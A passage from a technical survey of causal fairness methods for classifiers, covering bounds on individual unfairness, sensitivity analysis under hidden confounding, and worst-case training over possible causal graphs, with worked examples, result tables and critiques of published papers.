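To prove this, suppose first that p + q ≤ 1, so that the PIU is at most p + q. The right-hand side is 2(p + q) − 4pq, so it is enough to show that 4pq ≤ p + q. We have 4pq ≤ (p + q)², because the difference is (p − q)², and (p + q)² ≤ p + q, because p + q ≤ 1. If p + q > 1, the same argument works with rejection rates in place of acceptance rates.

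| p | q | Exact range of the PIU | PIU if independent | Bound used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

When both rates are close to 0 or both are close to 1, the bound is nearly twice the exact worst case. It can also exceed 1, and then it gives no information. It is still much tighter than a general result from the optimisation literature, where the factor is 200 instead of 2.

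The factor of 2 hardly matters for training, because doubling a penalty has the same effect as doubling its coefficient. The looser bound also suits gradient descent better, because it is a smooth function of p and q, while the exact worst case has a kink where p + q = 1.

The third row of the table shows the difference from an average-effect constraint, which limits only |p − q| and so always permits p = q = 0.5. With those values, the unfair effects could be absent or affect everyone.

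### The penalised objective and its weights

The classifier's parameters are chosen to minimise

average prediction loss + λ × [p̂(1 − q̂) + q̂(1 − p̂)],

where p̂ and q̂ are estimates of p and q, and λ is the penalty coefficient.

Both estimates are weighted averages of the classifier's acceptance probabilities over the training records. In the hiring graph, p̂ is calculated from the women's records. Each woman's weight is one divided by the estimated chance that someone with her qualifications is a woman, so after weighting, the women have the same mix of qualifications as all applicants.

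q̂ is calculated from data on men, who already have S = 1 and the number of children that goes with it. Their strength, however, should be what it would have been if they were women, so the weights favour men whose strength is typical of women. In a simplified case with equal numbers of women and men and no other attributes, a man gets a weight of 6 if three quarters of the people with his strength are women, and 2/3 if one quarter are. Separate statistical models, fitted before training, estimate the probabilities used in the weights. The method fails if some combination of attributes occurs in one sex only, because a weight then requires dividing by zero.

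Raising p by a small amount changes the penalty by (1 − 2q) times that amount, so the penalty lowers p if q is below one half and raises p if q is above one half. The same holds with p and q exchanged. A classifier that accepts few people in both cases will therefore tend to accept even fewer.

### Experiments on three datasets

The synthetic data follow the hiring graph, with the same unfair paths as before, and violate the additive-noise assumption of Chiappa and Gillam. The training set has 5,000 records and the test set has 1,000.

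The German credit data contain 1,000 loan applicants, with credit risk as the outcome. The unfair paths are the direct path from sex and the path through financial information such as savings. For the Adult census data, the authors used 34,001 training and 10,870 test records, and treated the direct path and all paths through marital status as unfair.

The comparison includes the average-effect method of Nabi and Shpitser, the additive-noise method of Chiappa and Gillam, and a classifier without the inputs on unfair paths. Chikahara repeated the experiments in the dissertation *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, using 20 random splits and slightly different synthetic data. The table gives the average test accuracies with a small neural network, and the last row gives the accuracy of predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

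| Method | Synthetic | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 88.0% | 77.1% | 83.2% |
| Average effect constrained | 84.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on the PIU bound | 80.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| Additive noise | 75.3% | 75.1% | 74.2% |
| Inputs on unfair paths removed | 76.6% | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| Same answer for everyone | 53% | 70% | 75% |

With the penalty, all the measures of unfairness that the authors could compute were close to zero. The average-effect method also brought the average effect close to zero. But on the synthetic data, where the true effects are known, it left both the PIU and the variation in effects between people with different attributes clearly larger than the penalty did. The additive-noise method also failed to remove this variation. On a second synthetic dataset that does satisfy the additive-noise assumption, the additive-noise method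 and the penalty performed almost equally well, with accuracies of 72.5% and 72.3%.

On German credit and Adult, the true PIU is unknown, and the average-effect method left the upper bound on it high. As the dissertation points out, a high bound means that unfairness to individuals can't be ruled out, but does not show that it occurs. On Adult, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the average effect under both methods, but reduced the PIU bound only under the new penalty. Accuracy also fell more steeply under the new penalty.

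### What a small bound does to the decisions

The bound can be close to zero only if p and q are both close to 0 or both close to 1. Suppose they are equal and an employer wants a guarantee that the PIU is at most 10%. Under the paper's bound, p must be below 2.6% or above 97.4%. Under the exact worst case, the limits are 5% and 95%. The bound is therefore severe mainly because it uses only the two overall rates, and its looseness adds only a little.

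This is too strict. For example, suppose an employer accepts the better-qualified half of applicants and ignores everything else. Sex does not affect qualifications in the hiring graph, so the true PIU is zero. But p and q are both 0.5, so the bound is 1, its value when everyone could be treated unfairly.

A classifier that omits sex and children is also perfectly fair in this graph. The paper lists all its unfairness measures as zero, including the bound. But the formula for the bound gives zero only if p is 0 or 1, so the paper probably reports the true effects instead.

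In the hiring graph, nothing influences sex, so p is the share of women the employer accepts. Driving the bound to zero means accepting nearly all women or nearly none. Decisions about men can still vary, because both p and q use the strength that applicants would have if they were women, and men's actual strength is higher.

The synthetic results fit this pattern. The classes are split 53% to 47%, so a classifier that gave everyone the same decision could not reach 80.1% accuracy. Women make up 40% of the applicants, and the equations imply that only about a quarter of women have a positive outcome, so accepting nearly all of them would limit overall accuracy to about 70%. If the bound really is close to zero, the classifier must therefore reject nearly all women while judging men individually. This counts as fair because the difference comes through strength, a permitted path, but it does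 not help qualified women.

On Adult, the penalised classifier is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, a difference no larger than the standard deviation across the 20 splits. Its scores still contain some information, since the area under the curve is 0.618, where random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. Without a fairness requirement, the area is 0.801. The severe bound is one possible cause of the low accuracy. Another is that the method restricts the use of marital status, which predicts income well. The additive-noise method and the removal of inputs also restrict its use, and they are no more accurate.

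The original paper reports that, with logistic regression on Adult, the penalty has a significantly lower error than removing inputs, because their intervals (24.1% to 25.5% and 25.9% to 27.3%) do not overlap. But the second interval is based on an error of 26.6%, while another table gives an accuracy of 74.4%, which implies an error of 25.6%. If 25.6% is correct, the intervals would overlap. The penalty's interval also includes 25%, the error of giving everyone the same answer.

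Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition "may be overly severe" and could reduce accuracy. They accept it because it needs only the two acceptance rates, which they can estimate without assuming additive noise, and because in their experiments their method is about as accurate as the additive-noise method, which aims at a weaker condition.

They also trained a classifier with the true PIU as the penalty, which is possible only on synthetic data. In the dissertation's version of this test, that classifier had an accuracy of 79.2% and a PIU of 3.2%, compared with 80.1% and 6.0% for the one trained with the bound. This suggests that penalising the bound instead lost little accuracy there. But both runs used the same λ, so the test does not show which penalty gives higher accuracy at the same level of fairness.

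### Tighter bounds from observed attributes

The employer who selects by qualifications looks suspicious only because the bound is computed over all applicants together. Among the better qualified, both acceptance rates are 1, and among the others both are 0. The worst case is therefore zero in each group, and so is the average over the two groups.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that computing bounds separately for people with the same background attributes and then averaging them never gives a wider range than computing bounds from overall rates. In the hiring graph, one could also group people by the strength they would have as women, since that strength is the same in both hypothetical cases. The classifier that omits sex and children would then get a bound of zero, as it should.

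Yan and colleagues measure the harm done by medical treatments and social policies, without training a classifier. They define direct harm as the share of people whom a treatment would make worse off through the direct path alone, and indirect harm as the same share for the path through a mediator. A cancer drug, for instance, could attack the tumour directly but weaken the patient through its toxicity. Even a randomised trial gives only a range for these shares, as it does for the PIU. The PIU counts people who would gain as well as those who would lose, so it measures unequal treatment more than harm.

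One of their examples shows why it matters to separate the paths. For half the population, the direct path would change a good outcome to a bad one, and the path through the mediator would change it back. For the other half, the direct path would change a bad outcome to a good one, and the path through the mediator would reverse that. Nobody is worse off in total, yet each path by itself harms half the population. A fairness rule for all paths together would be satisfied even if one of the two paths were discriminatory.

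For discrete data, the linear program of Wu and colleagues could bound the PIU directly. The PIU is the sum of P(r) over the lists of rules r for which the two decisions differ, so it is linear in the unknowns, as the effect is. If the post-processing mapping gives acceptance rates and each person keeps the same random draw in both cases, the chance of different decisions is the absolute difference between two rates. The worst case is then still convex in the mapping, so the min-max problem could limit individual unfairness without forcing p and q to the extremes.

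### Hidden confounders

So far, p and q have been known numbers. With hidden confounders, the data may give only ranges, say from p_min to p_max and from q_min to q_max. Chikahara and colleagues then use the penalty

q_max × (1 − p_min) + p_max × (1 − q_min).

Twice this value is a valid bound on the PIU, but it treats each rate as having its highest and lowest value at once. If both rates lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the bound is 1.08 and gives no information, although the exact worst case is 0.6.

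In a test on synthetic data with a hidden confounder, with the ranges calculated from known formulas, this version was fairer than the original penalty and the average-effect method. Its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 96.1% for the original penalty, 97.2% without a fairness requirement and 94.0% after removing the unfair input.

However, this test did not need ranges. The only unfair path was the direct one, and the classifier's inputs were S and two mediators. One can change S to 1 in the record of each person with S = 0 and see whether the classifier's decision changes. Nothing else influences S in these data, so the result also holds for the whole population, and the hidden confounder makes no difference.

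Ranges are necessary when the hidden confounder obscures how S affects a mediator on an unfair path. They are available only for certain graphs, and the formulas used in the test have kinks, which make it harder to guarantee that training converges.

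## Training for the worst case under hidden confounding

If nothing limits the strength of a hidden confounder, the bounds on an unfair effect can be too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues, for example, obtained intervals of width 1 on confounded data. Sensitivity analysis narrows the bounds by assuming such a limit. A predictor's owner can then calculate how unfair it could be at each limit, or train a new predictor whose worst case is acceptable at a chosen limit.

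### Correlated errors in a law school model

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) measures how unfair a counterfactually fair predictor can become as hidden confounding grows. Its main example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average G and their admission test score L. Race affects both G and L, and G affects L. Each variable is a function of its causes plus an error term that stands for everything unobserved.

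The designer trains the predictor on estimates of these errors, as in the additive-noise remedy of Kusner and colleagues, and assumes that the two errors are unrelated. In that case, a change of race leaves the prediction unchanged. But something unobserved, such as family wealth, could raise both scores and make the errors correlated. For each correlation p, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a second model to the same data with the correlation fixed at p.
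2. Use it to compute the scores that each student would have had with a different race.
3. Give these scores to the designer's predictor, which converts them into errors with its own equations.
4. Average the squared change in the prediction.

With more than two variables, a gradient search looks for the worst set of correlations, because they can't always all be at the limit at once. For example, if one error correlates equally with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed 0.71.

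Kilbertus and colleagues tested the method on US law school data and on a survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where the predictor estimates health from job satisfaction and similar scores. Unfairness generally grew with the permitted correlation but always stayed below the values for two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. However, the comparison mixes two quantities, because for the ordinary predictors they measured how far the outputs were from those of the fair predictor, not how much the outputs would change with race.

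The curves also may not show the effect of confounding. Suppose G = −S + e_G and L = G + e_L, and confounding makes e_L equal to 0.5e_G plus independent noise. A regression then finds L = 1.5G + 0.5S + noise, so the designer's error estimate is L − 1.5G − 0.5S. If S rises by 1, G and L both fall by 1, and the estimate changes by −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0. The regression's estimates of the separate effects of S and G on L are wrong, but they imply the correct total effect of S on L because nothing hidden affects S.

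The paper's polynomial equations produce the same cancellation if fitted without a penalty on the coefficients. The authors used one, which may explain much of the unfairness they measured. They themselves suspect that a slightly wrong model caused a jump at small correlations, and that numerical instability caused a rise at correlations above 0.9.

Path-specific fairness doesn't have this protection. Suppose only the direct path from race to L is unfair. If S rises by 1 along that path alone, G stays the same, and so does L, because race has no direct effect on L in this example. The designer's error estimate then falls by 0.5, and the prediction changes with it. Kilbertus and colleagues outline a path-specific version of their method but do not test it.

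### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding*, train a neural network with limits on three separate effects and do not assume additive errors. A constructed example shows what the effects are. A predictor estimates whether a defendant will get a long prison sentence. S is 1 for non-white defendants and 0 for white ones, and the mediator is a severe or mild criminal record. The groups are equally large, and everyone committed the same type of offence. Half of the non-white defendants and 20% of the white ones have severe records. The predictor gives these chances of a long sentence:

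| | Severe record | Mild record |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 20% |
| Non-white | 80% | 40% |

The average chance is therefore 60% for non-white defendants and 30% for white ones. If the predictor treated the non-white defendants as white but they kept their own records, their average would be 45%. Let h be their average if they also had the records they would have had as white people. The gap of 30 percentage points then splits into

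- a direct effect of 60% − 45%, or 15 points
- an indirect effect of 45% − h, which comes from the influence of race on criminal records
- a spurious effect of h − 30%, which comes from common causes of race and criminal records, such as birthplace.

The paper gives the direct effect the opposite sign, which does not change its size. Its main text also misprints the formula for the indirect effect, making the effect always zero, but the supplement has the correct formula.

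Only h is unknown. Anyone with the records and the predictor can calculate the other three averages, however strong the hidden confounding is. The direct effect is therefore exactly 15 points, and the indirect and spurious effects always add up to 15 points. Hidden confounding only makes the split between the indirect and spurious effects uncertain.

### What Γ limits

The limit on confounding comes from a sensitivity model by Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*. For a protected attribute with two values, it requires

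1/Γ ≤ P(u | z, S = 1) / P(u | z, S = 0) ≤ Γ,

where u is any hidden circumstance and z is a person's observed background. Among people with the same background, no hidden circumstance may be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. Equivalently, learning u changes the odds that a person has S = 1 by a factor of at most Γ. If Γ = 1, hidden circumstances are equally common in both groups and there is no confounding. As Γ grows without limit, the model permits confounding of any strength.

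Let r be the share of non-white defendants who would have severe records if they were white. Without confounding, r is 20%, the same as for actual white defendants. With Γ = 2, the circumstances that lead to severe records among white defendants could be anywhere from half to twice as common among non-white ones, so r could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. In general, r lies between max(0.2/Γ, 1 − 0.8Γ) and min(0.2Γ, 1 − 0.8/Γ). Since h = 20% + 0.5r, the range for r determines the ranges for the two uncertain effects.

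| Γ | Severe records if white (r) | Indirect effect, points | Spurious effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 17% to 24% | 13 to 17 | −2 to 2 |
| 2 | 10% to 40% | 5 to 20 | −5 to 10 |
| 5 | 4% to 84% | −17 to 23 | −8 to 32 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −25 to 25 | −10 to 40 |

With a fairness threshold of 10 points, the indirect effect is certainly unfair at Γ = 1.2 but undecided at Γ = 2.

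### From nested counterfactuals to bounds

The effects involve nested counterfactuals, but the sensitivity model bounds the result of a single intervention on the whole population. Schröder and colleagues connect the two in three steps.

1. They write the nested quantity as a sum over backgrounds z and mediator values m. Each term is the product of P(decision | S set to s0, m, z), P(m | S set to s1, z) and P(z), and each factor involves at most one intervention.
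2. They restrict the result to one group by subtracting the other group's contribution. At Γ = 2 in the example, 15% to 30% of all defendants would have severe records if everyone were white. The actual white defendants account for 10 points, which leaves 5 to 20 points for the non-white half, or 10% to 40% of that group.
3. They replace each unknown factor with the highest or lowest value that Γ allows.

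For real prison sentences, both the decision and the mediator need such bounds, each with its own Γ. For a predictor, the first factor is the network's output for the inputs s0, m and z. The network receives no other inputs, so hidden confounding between race and real sentences doesn't affect this factor. That leaves only the mediator's distribution to bound, with one Γ.

If the mediator has more than two values, Frauen and colleagues find the worst case by sorting the values by the predictor's output. They then raise the probabilities of the values with the highest outputs and lower the others, as far as Γ allows. This gives a formula for the inner maximisation, so no solver is needed. But the order can change whenever the network changes during training, so they have to recompute the worst case each time.

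The sensitivity model assumes no hidden confounders between a mediator and the outcome. This assumption is not restrictive when the outcome is a predictor's output, which depends only on the predictor's inputs. However, the fairness bounds also assume no hidden confounders between different mediators. A family problem that affects both schooling and criminal record would be one such confounder.

Schröder and colleagues apply the same procedure to the direct effect and report an interval for it. The interval is unnecessary when the predictor is known, because the records and the predictor determine the direct effect. The same is true in the earlier test by Chikahara and colleagues.

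### The training loop

Training chooses the network's parameters to minimise the prediction loss, subject to a threshold for each of the three effects. For each effect, the larger of the absolute values of its upper and lower bounds must stay below the threshold, so a large negative effect also counts as unfair.

Before training, two auxiliary models estimate how S depends on the background, and how the mediator depends on S and the background. The loop is then:

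1. Predict the outcome for the training records.
2. Compute both bounds on each effect for these predictions.
3. Update the network to reduce the loss plus a penalty for exceeding the thresholds. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several times.
4. Update the multipliers, which set the weight of each penalty, and return to step 1. Stop when the network meets all thresholds and the loss is low enough.

This is the augmented Lagrangian method. In its textbook form, a multiplier grows in proportion to the amount by which the worst-case effect exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.02, the worst-case effect is 0.10 and the step size is 10, the multiplier rises by 0.8. The owner therefore chooses a threshold rather than a penalty coefficient, as Ramirez and colleagues recommend. The method also includes a quadratic term, which adds curvature. Without that curvature, the solution jumped between extremes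 in the career-break example.

The published pseudocode updates the penalty multiplier by subtracting a multiple of the worst-case effect, so the penalty would weaken fastest when the network is most unfair. This is probably a mistake. The textbook rule subtracts a multiple of the remaining allowance (the threshold minus the effect), which is negative when the effect exceeds the threshold, so the penalty grows.

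### Learning only a mapping

An owner who can't retrain the model could apply the same limits to a post-processing mapping. If all inputs are discrete, the effects under each causal model are linear in the final decision rates, and the limits that Γ sets on the mediator's distribution are also linear. The exact dual linear program from the min-max problem would then find the best mapping without any multipliers. A neural network isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, but it can handle continuous inputs.

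In the sentencing example, let d be the difference between white defendants' chances of a long sentence under the predictor when their records are severe and when they are mild, which starts at 50 points. The worst-case indirect effect is d times the largest possible distance between r and 50%, and the worst-case spurious effect is d times the largest possible distance between r and 20%. With thresholds of 10 points, d can be at most 33 points at Γ = 1, 25 points at Γ = 2, and 12.5 points if Γ has no limit. The threshold on the direct effect separately limits how differently the mapping can treat the two groups when their records are the same, regardless of Γ.

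Like the mapping of Wu, Zhang and Wu, this one would still require records with the predictor's inputs and the true outcomes.

### Results on synthetic data

The main experiments use synthetic data with a binary protected attribute, background variable, mediator and outcome. Schröder and colleagues generated 20,000 records for each of several "confounding levels" from 1 to 4. The hidden variable affects S and the outcome in one setting, and S and the mediator in the other. They compared a standard network with two fair ones, one trained as if there were no hidden confounding and the other with the robust method. Both fair networks had thresholds of 0.02.

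The table gives the average bounds over five runs at level 2 of the first setting. The last column is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random scores.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Fair, ignoring confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
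| Fair, robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

At level 2, the robust network has the smallest effects and is only slightly less accurate, but this is its best result in this setting. At levels 1, 3 and 4, its area under the curve is 0.68, 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 0.86, 0.80 and 0.75 for the standard network. The 0.52 at level 3 is hardly better than guessing. In the second setting, the robust network scores between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the network that ignores confounding.

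The direct-effect comparison is also weak evidence of protection from hidden confounding. In this setting nothing hidden affects the mediator, so all three effects of a predictor are identifiable, and ignoring the confounder is correct. The network that ignored it still missed its threshold of 0.02, with a direct effect of at least 0.05 on average and a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. The difference between the two fair networks therefore reflects how well the optimisation worked.

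A further experiment, with continuous background variables and loose thresholds of 0.5, supports the same conclusion. The robust network had the larger area under the curve at three of four levels. But training apparently did not find the best network under the weaker thresholds, which should have at least as low a training loss as the robust network because any network that meets the robust thresholds also meets the weaker ones.

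The "confounding level" is the mean of the hidden variable, not a measure of confounding strength. The variable's variance is about 0.018 at every level, so about 95% of its values lie within 0.27 of the mean. A deviation of that size changes the odds of S = 1 by a factor of at most 1.3. Raising the level mainly changes how common S = 1 and positive outcomes are.

The comparison favours the robust network because it scores all three networks with the same bounds that the robust one was trained to reduce. The authors knew the true model and used it to check that the bounds contain the true effects when Γ is large enough. They could also have used it to compare the true effects of the three networks, which would have been a more independent test.

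The supplement also combines accuracy and fairness in one score, half the area under the curve minus half the average worst-case effect. It reports −0.47 for the robust network at level 2 and −0.81 for the network that ignores confounding. The effects in the table above give a score of about 0.38 for both networks, so either the score or the table must come from calculations other than those the paper describes.

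### Prison sentences

The real data come from the US Survey of Prison Inmates. The task is to predict drug offenders' sentences, limited to those of up to a year. The mediator is the offender's prison history, and the authors treat citizenship and the family's criminal history as unobserved. They trained the robust network with Γ = 2 and thresholds of zero.

The standard network predicts much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust network predicts similar lengths for both. The supplement lists two mean squared errors, 3.24 and 4.96, which presumably belong to the standard and robust networks respectively. If the unit is months, the typical error rises from 1.8 to 2.2 months. In a separate test, raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the error only slightly, so most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from requiring fairness at all.

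The similar sentence lengths follow almost directly from the constraints. The three effects add up to the gap between the groups, so setting them all to zero requires equal average predictions. This rules out differences even when they arise because the groups commit different types of drug offence, although the authors write that the type of offence should determine the sentence. An owner who agrees with them would have to relax the threshold for the spurious effect.

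### Choosing Γ

The guarantee holds only if Γ is at least as large as the true strength of confounding, and no one can determine that strength from the training records. In the sentencing example, the same records are consistent with every value of Γ in the table. An owner who assumes Γ = 1.2 when the true value is 2 would permit d = 30 points, and the indirect effect could be 12 points, above the limit of 10.

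Schröder and colleagues suggest comparing hidden confounding with an observed variable. An expert may be confident, for example, that no hidden factor is more strongly related to race than the type of offence is. *Applying Informal Benchmarking to the f-Sensitivity Model* describes how to turn this comparison into a number by leaving out the strongest observed variable, measuring the confounding this creates, and using the result as the limit. It extends the idea to a sensitivity model that limits average confounding. In simulations with a rare but extreme confounder, the average stayed nearly flat while the worst-case measure climbed. Γ is a worst-case limit, so a few unusual people can make it large. Any such benchmark can be too low, because a hidden factor may be stronger than every observed one.

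Experts sometimes know that confounding is weaker for certain people, and the model of Frauen and colleagues allows a stricter limit on confounding for those people. In a simulation where part of the population had no hidden confounding, using this knowledge halved the length of the interval at Γ = 1.5, from 0.74 to 0.37.

If nobody can justify a value for Γ, Schröder and colleagues recommend raising it until the interval includes zero. In the sentencing example, this happens for the indirect effect at Γ = 2.5. Anyone who believes there is no indirect effect must therefore also believe that some hidden circumstance is at least 2.5 times as common in one group as in the other. Frauen and colleagues apply the same test to the direct effect of stay-at-home orders on the growth of COVID-19 cases, and find that it remains negative for all Γ below 6.

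This test suits someone who wants to prove that a predictor is unfair. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove fairness, since a wide enough interval always includes it. To show that a predictor is fair, its owner should instead report the largest Γ at which both bounds stay within the threshold.

### Audits and newer sensitivity models

Sensitivity analysis can also be used to audit an existing classifier without retraining it. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş do this by building on the work of Kilbertus and colleagues. They add a simulated binary confounder at four strengths, refit the causal model each time, and estimate the share of decisions that change along forbidden paths. On German credit data, the share for the direct path from sex is 20%, and the lower end of its confidence interval never falls below 17%, above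 their threshold of 5%. The audit tries only one kind of confounder, so, unlike a bound, it doesn't give the worst case.

Fairness measures that don't use causal paths are also sensitive to flaws in the data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) examines common parity measures for three types of classifier on 14 datasets and finds that even minor biases in a dataset can undermine fairness assessments.

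Research from 2025 and 2026 has done more to develop sensitivity analysis than to train fair predictors with it. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a single parameter between −1 and 1 to measure the association that hidden confounding creates, much like the correlation in the law school model. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) keeps Γ but computes the bounds with a network trained in advance, which could help when a training loop needs them at every step.

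*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) limits the share θ of people whom hidden confounding can affect, but not how strongly it affects them. At θ = 0 the effect has a single value, and at θ = 1 the bounds are the same as with no assumption. Applying the formula to the sentencing example shows that even if confounding affects only 10% of defendants, the share of non-white defendants who would have severe records as white people could be anything from 0% to 36%.

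Sensitivity parameters are unnecessary with an instrument, which is a variable that influences who gets a treatment but affects the outcome only through that treatment. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses an instrument to learn the treatment rules that perform best in the worst case, and its bounds are valid at any strength of confounding. In its simulations with strong confounding, agreement with the best treatment choices fell to between 57% and 70% for methods that assumed no confounding, while the new methods stayed close to the ideal worst-case rule. For fairness, however, the instrument would have to influence a person's race or sex without affecting the mediators in any other way, and such variables are hard to find.

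## Training for the worst case over possible causal graphs

Most methods so far take the causal graph as given, so their bounds can exclude the true effect if an arrow points the wrong way. In *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) run the inner maximisation over different graphs that fit the data equally well. They limit the total effect of S on the prediction, not its effect along chosen paths, and retrain the predictor instead of adjusting its outputs.

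### Why data leave some arrows undirected

Suppose an insurer predicts medical costs from disability (S), income (I) and exercise (E). In the records, income and exercise are correlated, but among people with the same disability status they are unrelated. Three graphs explain this equally well:

- I ← S → E: disability lowers both income and exercise.
- I → S → E: low income leads to disability, which reduces exercise.
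- E → S → I: lack of exercise leads to disability, which lowers income.

In each of the three graphs, S is the only link between I and E, so I and E are uncorrelated among people with the same S. We could not tell the graphs apart even with unlimited records.

The records do rule out the graph I → S ← E. Under this graph, income and exercise would be unrelated overall but correlated among disabled people, because a disabled person with a high income would be more likely to have become disabled through lack of exercise.

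Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. Algorithms such as PC summarise the class in one partly directed graph, which has an arrow where the link has the same direction in every member and a plain line where the direction varies. Here the links between S and I and between S and E remain plain lines. Assuming linear equations or additive noise can determine more directions, but these assumptions may be false.

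### Listing the possible causes of S

An equivalence class can contain too many graphs to check one by one. But if there are no hidden confounders, we can estimate the total effect of S by comparing people who have the same values for the direct causes of S. Graphs in which S has the same direct causes therefore give the same estimate, so Li and colleagues list only the possible sets of direct causes.

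The candidates are the variables joined to S by a line. A subset of them is possible if every pair of its members is directly connected. In the example, the possible sets are the empty set, {I} and {E}. The set {I, E} is impossible because it would create the graph that the records rule out. Ten candidates give 11 possible sets if none are connected to each other and 1,024 if all are. When background knowledge turns some lines into arrows, a possible set must also not create a cycle.

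Each set implies a different effect. The table shows the effect of S on two predictors, assuming that disability is associated with one unit less income and one unit less exercise.

| Direct causes of S | What S lowers | Effect on I − E | Effect on I + E + 2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Income and exercise | 0 | 0 |
| Income | Exercise | +1 | +1 |
| Exercise | Income | −1 | +1 |

Li and colleagues use a similar example to argue for keeping variables that S may affect. An earlier method, from *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), predicts only from variables that S certainly does not affect, and the example has none. Li and colleagues point out that a difference such as I − E still helps prediction and is fair because the influence of S cancels out.

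However, the table shows that it cancels only if S has no direct causes. A weighted sum of the three variables has zero effect in all three cases only if all the weights are zero. With no tolerance, a linear predictor trained for the worst case would therefore predict the same cost for everyone.

Knowing the direction of one arrow can change this. If the insurer knows that income does not cause disability, it can rule out the second row, and I + S is fair in both remaining cases.

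### The objective and the training loop

Let f be the predictor and effect_i(m) the estimated effect of S on the prediction for person i, assuming that the m-th set of causes is the right one. Li and colleagues minimise

average of (Y_i − f(x_i))² + λ × max over m of [average of max(0, |effect_i(m)| − C)].

The penalty is zero for effects within the tolerance C and λ times the excess for larger ones. C resembles the fairness threshold τ, but the trained predictor may still exceed C because the penalty discourages larger effects without ruling them out. The penalty is averaged over people before the maximum is taken over graphs, so it never combines contradictory graphs for different people.

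Before training, a propensity model for each set estimates each person's chance of having S = 1, given the causes in that set. Training then alternates between the effect models and the predictor:

1. For each set, fit an effect model to the current predictions. Its target is f/e for people with S = 1 and −f/(1 − e) for the others, where e is the estimated propensity.
2. Find the set with the largest average violation.
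3. Update the predictor to reduce its error plus λ times that violation.
4. Return to step 1, because the new predictor has different effects.

As published, step 3 cannot make the predictor fairer, because its penalty contains only the outputs of the effect models, which stay fixed while the predictor changes. Since λ does affect the reported results, the code presumably makes the estimated effects change with the predictor. This would be easy with linear effect models, because their least-squares fit is a linear function of the predictions.

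The effect models also use all of a person's attributes, including those that S affects. Their average over everyone is the correct total effect, but their values for individuals are not individual effects. Suppose half of all people are disabled, S has no causes, and only one third of people at a certain income are disabled. If the predictor predicts a cost of 1 for everyone, the effect model for that income approaches (1/3)/(1/2) − (2/3)/(1/2) = −2/3. The penalty then treats identical predictions as unfair. Using only the attributes in the set of causes would avoid this.

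### Averaging over graphs and the problem of paths

The main comparison is with *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, in which Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) penalise the total effect where the partly directed graph determines it. They prove that the graph determines this effect if and only if no undirected edge touches S. Their penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions under the two values of S. To simulate these distributions, they draw the other variables in causal order, treating variables joined by undirected edges as one block.

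If a line does touch S, they list the possible directions of the lines around it and average the unfairness over the resulting graphs. An average can hide a violation. If the effect is 0.3 in one of three graphs and zero in the others, the average is 0.1, even though the first graph may be the true one. In four test cases with two to nine possible graphs, averaging did not necessarily give a worse trade-off between error and unfairness than knowing the right graph.

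Zuo and colleagues state that their method does not apply to path-specific or counterfactual effects. The method can treat an attribute such as strength as a legitimate ground for a hiring decision, but only by setting everyone's strength to the same value. A path-specific effect instead requires two values of sex at once, one for children and another for strength. If a line joins children and strength in the graph, the simulation draws both together for a single value of sex, so it cannot use a different value for each.

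The direction of that line also determines which paths exist. A path from sex through children and then strength exists only if children affect strength, and someone must then judge whether that path is fair. So an effect along chosen paths may still depend on the graph, even when nothing recorded causes sex and the total effect of sex is therefore identifiable.

### Results on synthetic data

Li and colleagues generated random linear models with 10 to 40 variables and twice as many arrows. They drew 1,000 records from each and learned the graphs with PC. They measured unfairness as the root mean squared change in the prediction when S changes in the true model. The table gives the average results for 10 variables and noise of 1.5, each followed by its spread.

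| Method | Prediction error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, no penalty | 0.576 ± 0.218 | 0.195 ± 0.232 |
| S removed | 0.587 ± 0.219 | 0.150 ± 0.208 |
| Only variables that S certainly does not affect | 0.747 ± 0.293 | 0.128 ± 0.200 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.644 ± 0.262 | 0.137 ± 0.187 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.623 ± 0.210 | 0.119 ± 0.175 |

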